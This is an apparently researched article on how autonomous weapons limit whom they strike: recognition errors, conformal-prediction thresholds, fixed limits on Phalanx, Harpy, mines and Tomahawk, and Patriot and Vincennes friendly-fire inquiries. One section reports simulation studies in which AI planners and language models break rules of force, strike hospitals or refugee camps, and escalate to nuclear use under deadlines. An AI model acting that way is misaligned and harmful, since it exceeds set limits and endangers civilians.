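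Bad weather affects air defence too, at least when it relies on cameras. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested how well several versions of YOLO, a widely used recogniser, found drones in different conditions. Snow reduced performance most, followed by fog and then rain. Oddly, rain and fog together did less harm than either alone, so the test conditions may not represent real weather well. The order stayed the same when drones had to be located more precisely, but the size of the loss then varied much more between versions. A test of one version would therefore be a poor guide to the next, even after a routine software update.

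Camera height also affects recognition. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, describes two older recognisers that lost 30% and 50% of their performance when researchers switched from ground-level to aerial photographs. A munition that circles high up and then dives goes through a similar change of view within a single attack.

None of this supports a ranking of sea, air and land. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests how well software finds people in drone imagery of disasters, notes that earlier robustness tests for drone imagery each cover a different task, a narrower set of disturbances or a different domain. One tracks objects in drone video, one adds haze to general scenes and one uses images taken at sea. A fair comparison would need the same recogniser, the same kind of error and an equally severe disturbance in all three settings.

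### A statistical guarantee and the assumption behind it

Engineers can do better than pick a threshold because it sounds strict. Conformal prediction is a method for deriving the threshold from data in a way that limits the error rate, whatever the quality of the recogniser. In its common "split" form, which *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) sets out, engineers first put aside *n* labelled pictures that played no part in training. For each picture they calculate a strangeness score, for instance one minus the confidence that the recogniser gave to the correct label. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take as the cut-off the one at position

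$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where *α* is the error rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean "round up". With 99 pictures and a tolerated error rate of 5%, *k* is 0.95 × 100, so the cut-off is the 95th-lowest score.

Suppose that score is 0.70. For any new object, the software keeps every label whose strangeness is at most 0.70, which means a confidence of at least 0.30. An object with confidences of 0.62 for "tank", 0.33 for "harvester" and 0.05 for "lorry" keeps the first two labels. If the criterion is that "tank" must be the only label left, the weapon holds fire. An object with a confidence of 0.91 for "tank" keeps only that label, so the weapon may strike.

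The correct label is guaranteed to be among those kept at least 95% of the time. This is because the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 others, so its strangeness is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 95 of those places are at or below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the recogniser is poor, but more labels then stay on each list, so the weapon holds fire more often.

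That 95% covers all objects together, so a commander could easily read too much into it. If the weapon examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are tanks, the guarantee allows about 50 lists without the correct label. All 50 could belong to civilian vehicles that the software has labelled only as "tank". The weapon would then have 50 wrong targets and at most 20 right ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirms with medical images that the guarantee does not hold for individual classes.

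Calibrating on civilian vehicles alone solves this part of the problem. Engineers could collect 999 pictures of civilian vehicles and let the weapon strike only if a new object scores higher for "tank" than all of them. A new civilian vehicle from the same source is as likely to score highest as each of the other 999, so the chance that it passes is at most 0.001. The earlier example of the town used this value for *q* and still had five expected wrong strikes. Reducing *q* to the one in five million that the example required would take 4,999,999 pictures.

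All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new object must be like a random draw from the calibration images. Snow, a different country or the start of the harvest breaks this assumption. In the medical study, the guarantee failed even when the researchers changed only the mix of classes, not the images themselves.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a method that speeds up optimisation software, that a shift in conditions of size *ρ* lowers the guaranteed rate by at most *ρ*. The size *ρ* is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. If a fifth of the objects in the new setting are of a kind missing from the calibration pile, *ρ* is 0.2 and a 95% guarantee becomes a 75% guarantee. The effect is much worse for rare errors. If only one civilian vehicle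 in a hundred is of an unfamiliar kind, the limit on *q* rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the five expected wrong strikes in the town could become 55. The number would reach 55 only if the recogniser mistook every unfamiliar vehicle for a tank, but it could come close if those vehicles were all one common model of harvester.

Statisticians have several ways to repair the calibration. If the mix of pictures has changed but each kind of picture still goes with the same label, engineers can give more weight to the calibration pictures that resemble the new setting. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes that this restores the guarantee if the weights are right. No weighting can help with a vehicle that is missing from the calibration pictures. Another method gives stronger guarantees against chosen types of change, but *Non-exchangeable Conformal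 Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that its users must know precisely which types to expect, and found that it produced longer lists of labels than necessary. The simplest repair is to collect and label new pictures in the new setting and calibrate again. A navy watching the same strait for months can do that, but an army advancing into a town it has never photographed from the right height probably can't.

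### Whether AI agents keep to rules on force

Some engagement criteria don't require target recognition. Ordinary code can check the weapon's position against a boundary or the time against a deadline. Whether the software will stay within such limits becomes a question when a trained model plans the attack or interprets the rules, and researchers have begun to test this in simulations.

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained software to plan air strikes in a detailed wargame simulator. The plans had to keep crewed aircraft alive, maintain fuel reserves and keep the force out of closed airspace. The researchers trained each planner on 8,000 simulated missions and tested it on 200 new ones in each of five scenarios. A planner trained only for a high mission score broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. Another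 was restricted to plans that had passed a separate risk model, and that planner's estimated violation rate stayed within the permitted 5% in every scenario.

Some of the other planners had to keep violations low only on average, which could hide a bad scenario. The paper's example is a plan that never breaks a limit in one situation but breaks it 10% of the time in another. If the two situations are equally common, the average is 5%, though every violation happens in the second. In the simulator, a planner could meet its average and still break limits almost four times as often as allowed in a single scenario. Averaging a weapon's test results over desert and town would be just as misleading if an army intends to use the weapon in the town.

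The same study shows that even a modest claim requires many trials. If the true violation rate is 5%, the chance of *n* missions in a row without a violation is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. It therefore takes 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, and 2,995 to show that it is no higher than 0.1%. Bagci and colleagues also point out that a planner that always stands down never commits a violation, so the number of violations means little without the number of missions flown.

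For large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, the evidence is mostly about law in general. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models averaged between 81% and 95% correct. These scores measure knowledge of the rules, not whether a model would follow them.

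*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing conduct by having nine models choose a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real wars since 1945. Legally compliant answers ranged from 92% for the best model to 31% for the worst, a small model that can run on a laptop. Compressing that small model further, as designers might do to fit it into a weapon, cut its compliance to 7.5%. The models that broke the law most often also failed most often to mention the legal constraint, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to recognise it. The best model's decision quality scored 0.94 on open ground, 0.87 in mixed and coastal settings, and 0.80 in towns. That fits the idea that crowded settings are harder, but only 18 scenarios were on open ground, and the kind of war probably differed along with the terrain. Three of the tested models also served as judges,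 using checklists written by military lawyers, and this may have favoured those three.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models that are now old. In each run, one model played six imaginary countries, each choosing three actions a turn for 14 turns. Depending on the model, between 16.7% and 66.7% of runs included at least one strike on a civilian target such as a hospital or a refugee camp. A run counted even if only one of its roughly 250 actions was such a strike. Half the available actions were attacks or similar uses of force, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. The published method describes no rules on force for the countries to follow, so the result concerns how the models act without set limits.

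Time pressure can also change a model's behaviour. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but turned to nuclear escalation when it faced a deadline. The paper suggests that safety training may produce restraint that depends on context. Important limits should therefore be set in code outside the model, where deadlines and clever arguments cannot change them.

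A simulation of drones guarding an area gives this some support. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) let language models direct the defending drones. When a cheap model could choose only among options researchers had written in advance, the share of intruders that got through was 38 percentage points lower than when it could set the priorities itself. A stronger model that set its own priorities did about as well as the cheap model restricted to the prewritten options. But the simulation used moving points on a flat map, measured successful defence, and involved no legal rules.

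### An opponent who adapts, and facts no picture contains

Engineers can improve their software against a fixed test set, but an enemy will adapt to the software. Ullah and colleagues tested a simple case by disguising the intruders as birds, using pictures of real drones built from stuffed birds with their mechanical parts still visible. The stronger model dropped intruders from pursuit in 1% to 16% of its decisions before the disguise and in 59% to 61% after it. Adding a one-sentence warning to the model's instructions reduced this to between 0% and 25%, but somebody had to know about the disguise to write the warning.

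This disguise made a weapon hold fire. An exception for protected objects would have the same effect if soldiers learned to imitate those objects. If enemy troops start driving ordinary vans, an army that wants to keep hitting them must loosen the target profile, which endangers civilians by raising *q* for every other van in the district. Decoys instead draw fire by resembling a target. In either case, an enemy will look for the condition in which the recogniser does worst, so the score in that condition matters more than the average, though nobody may have thought to test that condition.

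Even a recogniser that never made a mistake would miss a tank crew's surrender by radio. Information that should rule out a building as a target may be in a file. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the American military overlooked a note identifying one of its targets as a school before a strike hit it. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. This could catch a school that has been on the map for years, but it would not detect that families had taken shelter in a warehouse the night before.

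## Fixed limits in use at sea, in air defence and against radars

The autonomous weapons that have been in service longest hardly depend on image recognition. A gun that defends a ship measures an object's speed and heading, and a munition that attacks radars homes in on their signals. These criteria are much easier to program than a rule such as "fire only at tanks".

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) compiled a list of 381 military systems from public sources for SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Of these, 154 could carry out at least part of the targeting process autonomously. Among the 154, 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement, 50 only advised an operator who decided whether to fire, 31 were unclear, and 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed. Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles under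 human supervision. They switch to autonomous firing only when an attack comes too fast for a person to respond. The survey counts models of weapon, not shots fired, and it leaves out torpedoes and other guided munitions because the data would have taken too long to collect.

### Stopping projectiles, at sea and on land

The Phalanx is an American radar-directed gun that protects a ship at close range. As Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it, the gun fires only at objects that are getting closer, that will hit the ship if they stay on course, and whose speed lies between two limits that the crew can adjust. Its target profile is therefore

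$$P = (\text{distance is falling}) \land (\text{predicted path meets the ship}) \land (v_{\min} \le v \le v_{\max})$$

where *v* is the object's speed. Suppose a crew sets the limits at 150 and 1,500 metres per second. A missile that approaches at 300 metres per second meets all three conditions. An airliner crossing several kilometres away at 250 metres per second fails the second, and a helicopter coming in to land on the ship at 50 metres per second fails the third. A friendly fighter that flies straight at the ship at 300 metres per second meets all three, just like the missile.

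That fighter needs a safeguard other than the profile. Many longer-range air defences send out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but this equipment is uncommon on close-in guns. The query can also confirm only that an aircraft is friendly, so a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. Operators of air defences generally also limit where the weapon may fire, by entering the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and marking zones where it is safe to fire. They also limit when the weapon may fire by itself. On ships with Aegis, a much larger American combat system, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

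Similar weapons defend places on land against rockets and mortar shells. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and may recommend letting it fall if it threatens nothing important. The Centurion, a land-based version of the Phalanx, fires only at incoming projectiles, whereas the Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason is the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders. The engineers who adapted the gun could keep projectiles as targets because a mortar shell doesn't look like anything civilian, even above a city. They had to drop surface targets because a vehicle driving towards the gate of a base is much harder to judge. This suggests that the type of target matters more than whether the gun is at sea or on land.

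Active protection systems do the same job for a single armoured vehicle. Sensors measure the speed and path of an approaching rocket or missile, and the system fires a rocket or a blast of pellets to destroy it or knock it off course. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that takes half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. Because there is so little time to react, all 17 models in the SIPRI survey carry out the whole engagement without a person. The crew can switch the system off but cannot approve or veto a shot.

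Active protection systems work in towns, where ground combat is most confusing, because their targets are again projectiles. They mainly endanger people standing near the vehicle. Many models use explosive rounds, and as of 2017 the United States had never fielded an active protection system, partly because of the threat to civilians and friendly troops. Israel's Trophy system reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza war. But a system that identifies every rocket correctly can still injure a soldier walking beside the tank, because none of its criteria concern people nearby.

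### Munitions that attack radars

Israel's Harpy, an offensive weapon, has limits on target, area and time, but nobody controls it after launch. It flies by satellite navigation or a programmed route to the area where it may attack, and only then switches on its seeker. If it cannot find a radar of the preferred type, it can switch to a lower-priority one. Loitering munitions that find no target usually destroy themselves, though some can return to base.

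The time limit is loose. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radar signals. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only if the pilot launches it at a radar already known to be there. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours and search for radars nobody has located. If a relevant change happens every two hours on average, the ageing formula puts the chance that the user's assessment is out of date by the end of the flight at about 4% for the HARM and 74% for the Harpy.

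An enemy air-defence radar will still be a military object after 2.7 hours, but its surroundings are more likely to have changed in a way that matters, for example if its crew has parked it beside a clinic. Boulanin and Verbruggen found no existing weapon that could detect whether there were civilians or civilian objects around its target. The anti-radar munition therefore largely solves the problem of distinction, but proportionality still depends on an estimate that may be hours old.

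A later Israeli munition, the Harop, lets users choose between full autonomy and human control. They apparently reserve full autonomy for attacks on air defences. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, an operator watches through the munition's cameras and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop under human control in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, when it hit six Armenian targets, including artillery, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. A radar seeker could not have identified who was in the bus. All these targets are on land, so users seem to choose the mode by type of target rather than by environment.

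### Torpedoes and naval mines

Germany's Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller, picked up by two underwater microphones. American aircraft began dropping a similar torpedo, the Fido, on German submarines in May 1943. Propeller noise is a crude target profile because merchant ships have propellers too. The main limit was the torpedo's short search. Firing one without a target ahead would have wasted it, so in practice a person always chose the ship or submarine first. For this reason, Scharre and Horowitz do not class homing torpedoes as autonomous weapons.

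The person who lays a naval mine chooses the place but not the ship. An ordinary contact mine has about the widest target profile possible at sea, because any hull that touches it can set it off. Governments responded in 1907 with a Hague Convention on automatic contact mines, an early example of pre-set limits written into law. It requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo when it misses. The Convention also forbids laying these mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial shipping. States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and, if they stop watching a minefield, must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.

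The technical conditions restrict a mine in time and place but do not require it to distinguish a warship from a ferry, so an anchored mine in working order can meet all of them and still sink a ferry. Keeping ferries away depends on warnings and surveillance, and a state can delay the warning for military reasons. In effect, the drafters relied on controlling the environment because the technology of 1907 offered no useful control over the target.

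The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, held a sonar and a homing torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. Its software discarded the sounds of surface ships and released the torpedo only for an acoustic signature that matched a hostile submarine. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, the risk of an unintended engagement was extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay and avoided them. Hundreds of freighters could pass overhead without meeting the criteria, whereas a contact mine in the same water would endanger any freighter whose hull reached deep enough.

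### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The anti-ship version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The US Navy wanted to sink Soviet ships about 250 nautical miles (460 kilometres) away, far beyond the range of the launching ship's own sensors, so satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders had to supply the target's position. According to the Naval Submarine League, the missile was apparently usable only at less than 50 miles without such help.

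The information was always somewhat old. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a naval enthusiast's article that draws on a book by the historian Norman Friedman, puts the usual delay between sensor and launching ship at several hours in the early 1970s and less than an hour once the system was in operation. Even an hour matters a great deal, because the ship keeps moving. If it can travel in any direction at speed *v* for a time *t*, the area in which it could be is

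$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

If a ship can make 30 knots, or about 56 kilometres an hour, and its position report is an hour old when a missile is launched on a half-hour flight, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 21,800 square kilometres when the missile arrives. With a report made at launch, the circle would be about 2,400 square kilometres, because cutting the time to a third cuts the area to a ninth. At the density used earlier for the open sea, one civilian vessel per hundred square kilometres, the larger circle would hold about 218 civilian vessels and the smaller one about 24. Planners could narrow the area by estimating the target's course, and they tried to route the missile so that its seeker would not come across merchant ships.

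If the missile reached the expected position and found nothing, it began to search. The reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes a winding flight in which one receiver picked up enemy radar emissions while the missile's own radar locked on to a ship. The receiver could in principle keep the missile away from merchant ships, since few carry the kind of radar found on a Soviet cruiser. But this criterion worked only if the target had its radar on. Some reports claim that the receiver could recognise only the height-finding radar used on a class of two Soviet helicopter carriers.

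Naval Gazing gives the results of a simulation from the 1980s.

| Result | Missiles | Share of 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended ship | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Hit no ship | 61 | 44% |

The Navy wanted 90% to hit the intended ship. About one hit in ten was on a neutral vessel, even though the missile searched for warships in an area of sea that planners had chosen in advance. These figures come second-hand from one simulation, and nobody can convert them into an error rate for a real ocean without knowing how much traffic the simulation included. They do show that a weapon with all the usual limits on target, area and time could still perform badly at sea.

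A commander therefore had good reasons to be reluctant to fire. The position might be nearly an hour old, the launching ship could not correct the missile in flight, and a shot that hit no enemy wasted an expensive weapon even if it harmed nobody. Supporters of the missile replied that hitting any enemy ship half the time was respectable, and that the threat of attack from beyond the horizon would have unsettled Soviet crews. CNAS describes a more general American caution about weapons that search for their own targets, because they pose a higher risk to friendly forces and civilians. The US Navy never fired the missile at an enemy and withdrew it in the 1990s, but this is only weak evidence of reluctance, since the Cold War ended without the fleet battle the Navy had bought it for.

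### Crowded water

Fixed limits at sea are less dependable near coasts and in long-range attacks. The case for them usually assumes open ocean, but Kraska (2025) notes in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era* that most major naval battles took place near land, and China's long-range missiles now threaten American warships far from its shores. Close to a coast, warships mix with ferries and fishing boats, so there are more non-targets per square kilometre. In a long-range attack, the target has more time to move before the missile arrives, so the missile must search a larger area.

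Crowded waters affect some naval weapons more than others. A gun that shoots down missiles can use the same target profile in a busy strait, because it fires at objects in the air and freighters are on the surface, though its crew must make sure that stray rounds will not hit one. If the crew also lets the gun fire at fast boats, a pilot launch or a tourist speedboat could look like an attacker. An anti-ship missile depends heavily on how well its seeker tells ships apart.

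Newer missiles seem to be much better at this than the Tomahawk was. Norway's Naval Strike Missile compares the infrared image of a ship with three-dimensional models made from photographs, and its users can set the zones in which it may attack, its direction of approach and a minimum flight time. Its manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the chance of an accidental attack on a civilian ship at close to zero, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report no test results to confirm this. According to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*, the American LRASM anti-ship missile would be able to sink one particular ship in a busy shipping lane. The article was written before the missile entered service and gives no error rate.

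The same article counts merchant ships among the LRASM's possible targets, but a better seeker cannot determine their legal status, which usually depends on what they carry or do. During the 1991 Gulf War, the surveillance network that the US Navy had built for the Tomahawk directed coalition ships towards suspicious vessels, which greatly reduced the number they had to inspect. People still had to board those vessels to learn what they were carrying. By Friedman's account, boarding parties found artillery shells for the Iraqi army under cargoes of baby food.

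### What the weapons in service have in common

Most of these weapons fit the pattern the ICRC describes, in which armed forces aim autonomous weapons at objects that are military by nature and mostly use them where there are no civilians. In its 2026 summary of practice, the ICRC adds that many of the weapons are fixed in place and that an operator watches almost all of them in real time. It names mines as the exception, because armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions and caused unacceptable harm to people. The ICRC gives no counts, and for supervised close-in guns and active protection systems it relies on a 2015 paper by Scharre and Horowitz, so the summary is a better guide to established practice than to the newest weapons.

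According to PAX, the older air defences raised fewer concerns because they had simple target profiles, operators on the spot and a static position, which means that the user knows roughly where force will occur. "Static" is a loose description of PAX's own examples, the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, because both move with the warships that carry them, though they do stay with their users.

The weapons in this section differ widely in how far they share these features.

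| Weapon | What triggers it | Limits on place and time | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Fast object on course to hit the ship | Close range; safe firing zones | Yes |
| Centurion | Incoming projectile | Surroundings of the base; safe firing zones | Yes |
| Active protection | Projectile approaching the vehicle | Immediate surroundings of the vehicle | Only by switching it off |
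| Harpy | Radar signal | Programmed area; at least 2.7 hours of flight | No |
| Zaunkönig torpedo | Propeller noise | Short run towards a chosen ship | No |
| CAPTOR mine | Sound of a hostile submarine | Anchored in deep water | No |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Ship on radar, ideally with matching emissions | Search around an estimated position | No |

The projectile defences have nearly every advantage: a narrow target profile, a small area, a time frame of seconds and a user close by. Their long service is good evidence that these features work in combination, but much weaker evidence for the effect of any one of them, because armed forces have rarely removed one and kept the rest.

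### Separating limits from supervision

Adding a supervisor to the earlier formula for expected wrong strikes shows why this matters:

$$E = d \times A \times q \times (1-s)$$

Here *s* is the share of wrong strikes that the supervisor prevents. Suppose two weapons each meet one non-target per mission. One has a *q* of 0.0001 and no supervisor. The other has a *q* of 0.001, and its supervisor stops nine wrong strikes in ten. Both will average one wrong strike in 10,000 missions, so their service records would look the same. If an army used each weapon without supervision in the town from the earlier example, with its 5,000 non-targets, the first would average half a wrong strike per mission and the second would average five.

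The real value of *s* is hard to estimate, even for a well-run system. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a supervisor may be too late to prevent a first wrong engagement against a fast target but can shut the system down before it makes more. Supervision might therefore be of little use for a single shot but very useful over a long series. *s* can even be negative if a supervisor orders a strike despite contrary data from the machine, as has happened in air defence.

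There is little combat evidence of how well limits work in weapons that nobody supervises. Active protection systems come closest, since no person can intervene in a single shot, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that these systems had seen little combat and that little was known about their effects on civilians. The CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk were meant for a war that never happened. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe only one combat use of the Harpy family, by Azerbaijan in 2016, and an operator was reportedly in control. Navies have used homing torpedoes in major wars, but a person chose each target just before firing.

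Mines have a long combat record without supervision, and they have done great harm to civilians. But a contact mine has an extremely crude target profile, and many mines stay active for years. Their record shows that weak limits fail without supervision, but it doesn't show whether narrow limits would also fail.

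## Accident investigations in air defence and at sea

Air defences have shot down friendly aircraft and several passenger airliners, even though many people expect fixed criteria to work best against targets in the air. Accident investigators can learn things that are missing from a service record, because they can compare what the sensors recorded with what the crew believed and what the aircraft was doing.

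### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is an American truck-mounted missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles but could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Late on 22 March, a crew mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both people on board.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot's software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query. When the Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its flight profile matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display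 showed such a missile coming directly at them. The Tornado did not answer an IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The software had applied its criteria correctly, the crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, and the missile hit the object they had aimed at. A weapon can stay within its limits and still hit the wrong target, because the limits are defined by sensor readings, and a friendly aircraft can produce the readings expected of an enemy missile. More reliable software with the same criteria would have produced the same result.

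The RAF board thought the criteria were partly at fault. They were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board wanted "much tauter" criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria can do harm without any benefit, because if the enemy has no missile of a certain type, every alert for that type is false. But narrower criteria depend on good intelligence about the enemy's arsenal, and a battery that ignores a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar.

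Identification failed on both sides. The Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, which is doubtful if its whole IFF unit had lost power.

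The crew also knew little about the rest of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The board thought the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

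DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF transponder. On that explanation, the remedy would be a better transponder. The RAF board also listed the transponder among eight contributory factors, but its list begins with the Patriot's criteria.

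### Two batteries that agreed

Eleven days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary that Central Command released after 20 months. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made all three more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

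Agreement between detectors is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If two radars each independently mistake one aircraft in 100 for a missile, both will be wrong about the same aircraft once in 10,000 cases. If both run the same software and a certain flight path causes it to make this mistake, both will be wrong about once in 100, and the second report adds no evidence. It is unclear which case was closer to the truth in 2003, because the summary does not explain how anyone mistook a jet for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures, again without details. The published findings are therefore not enough to tell whether narrower criteria would have saved White.

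In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed all three incidents, writes that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy one. A radar is a military object whoever owns it, so its stable legal classification does not protect an army from its own weapons. Munitions that hunt radars without supervision therefore also need a signal that shows whose radar it is.

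The same review shows that the Patriot was successful against Iraqi missiles but operated in an unfavourable setting. In 30 days, nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas it defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query and that enemy missiles never answer. A failure to reply then raises the odds that an object is an enemy missile fiftyfold, but only from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 80. The rest of the evidence has to come from the object's flight profile. If the criteria for that profile are loose, most of the silent objects that meet them may be friendly.

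### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board wanted better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air defences. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control, because crews had been working with a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a US Army briefing had already identified a gap in training. After 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, according to the briefing, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

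The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. None of the recommendations it published would directly change the Patriot's criteria, which the Americans were responsible for revising.

Patriot units had already tried giving operators more control during the 1991 Gulf War. In the first days of the war, computers decided when Patriots fired, according to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, an official American account. Signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming pods and even airport radars created false targets. Technicians changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars, and units switched to manual firing. The crew that shot down the Tornado 12 years later also made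 the decision to fire, but their display showed an incoming missile, and they had neither the information nor the training to doubt it. Requiring a person's approval does little good if that person cannot check the software's conclusion.

### Close-in guns and exercises

Ships' close-range defensive guns have also hit friendly vessels. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallised fibres that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, according to a later Pentagon account. Drifting chaff should be too slow to pass the Phalanx's usual speed test, so either the settings were loose or the radar misjudged what it was tracking.

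Five years later, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri used the same type of gun in a Pacific exercise and shot down the American A-6 aircraft that was towing its target. Both crew members survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the danger area. The gun could not distinguish the approaching aircraft from the target, so the officer was supposed to wait until the aircraft was clear.

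In a similar but far deadlier accident in May 2020, an Iranian warship hit the navy's own support vessel Konarak during an exercise and killed 19 sailors (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). Iranian state television said the Konarak had been setting out targets and had stayed too close to one. Even on a closed range, with no enemy and a planned timetable, safety depended on everyone being where the planners expected.

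### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The naval analyst Steven Wills told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the crew thought the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly and that its data showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

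The Patriot crews relied too much on a wrong classification, while crew members on the Vincennes misread correct data. Telling operators to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but made things worse with the Patriots in Kuwait. Software that blocked firing at a climbing aircraft, and that the captain could not override, would have saved the airliner. It would also have stopped the ship from firing at a real attacker that climbed before it dived.

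On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Like the Vincennes, it was an Aegis ship, but it had far better sensors and networks. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the loss "all the more puzzling" for that reason. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, explains much of what happened.

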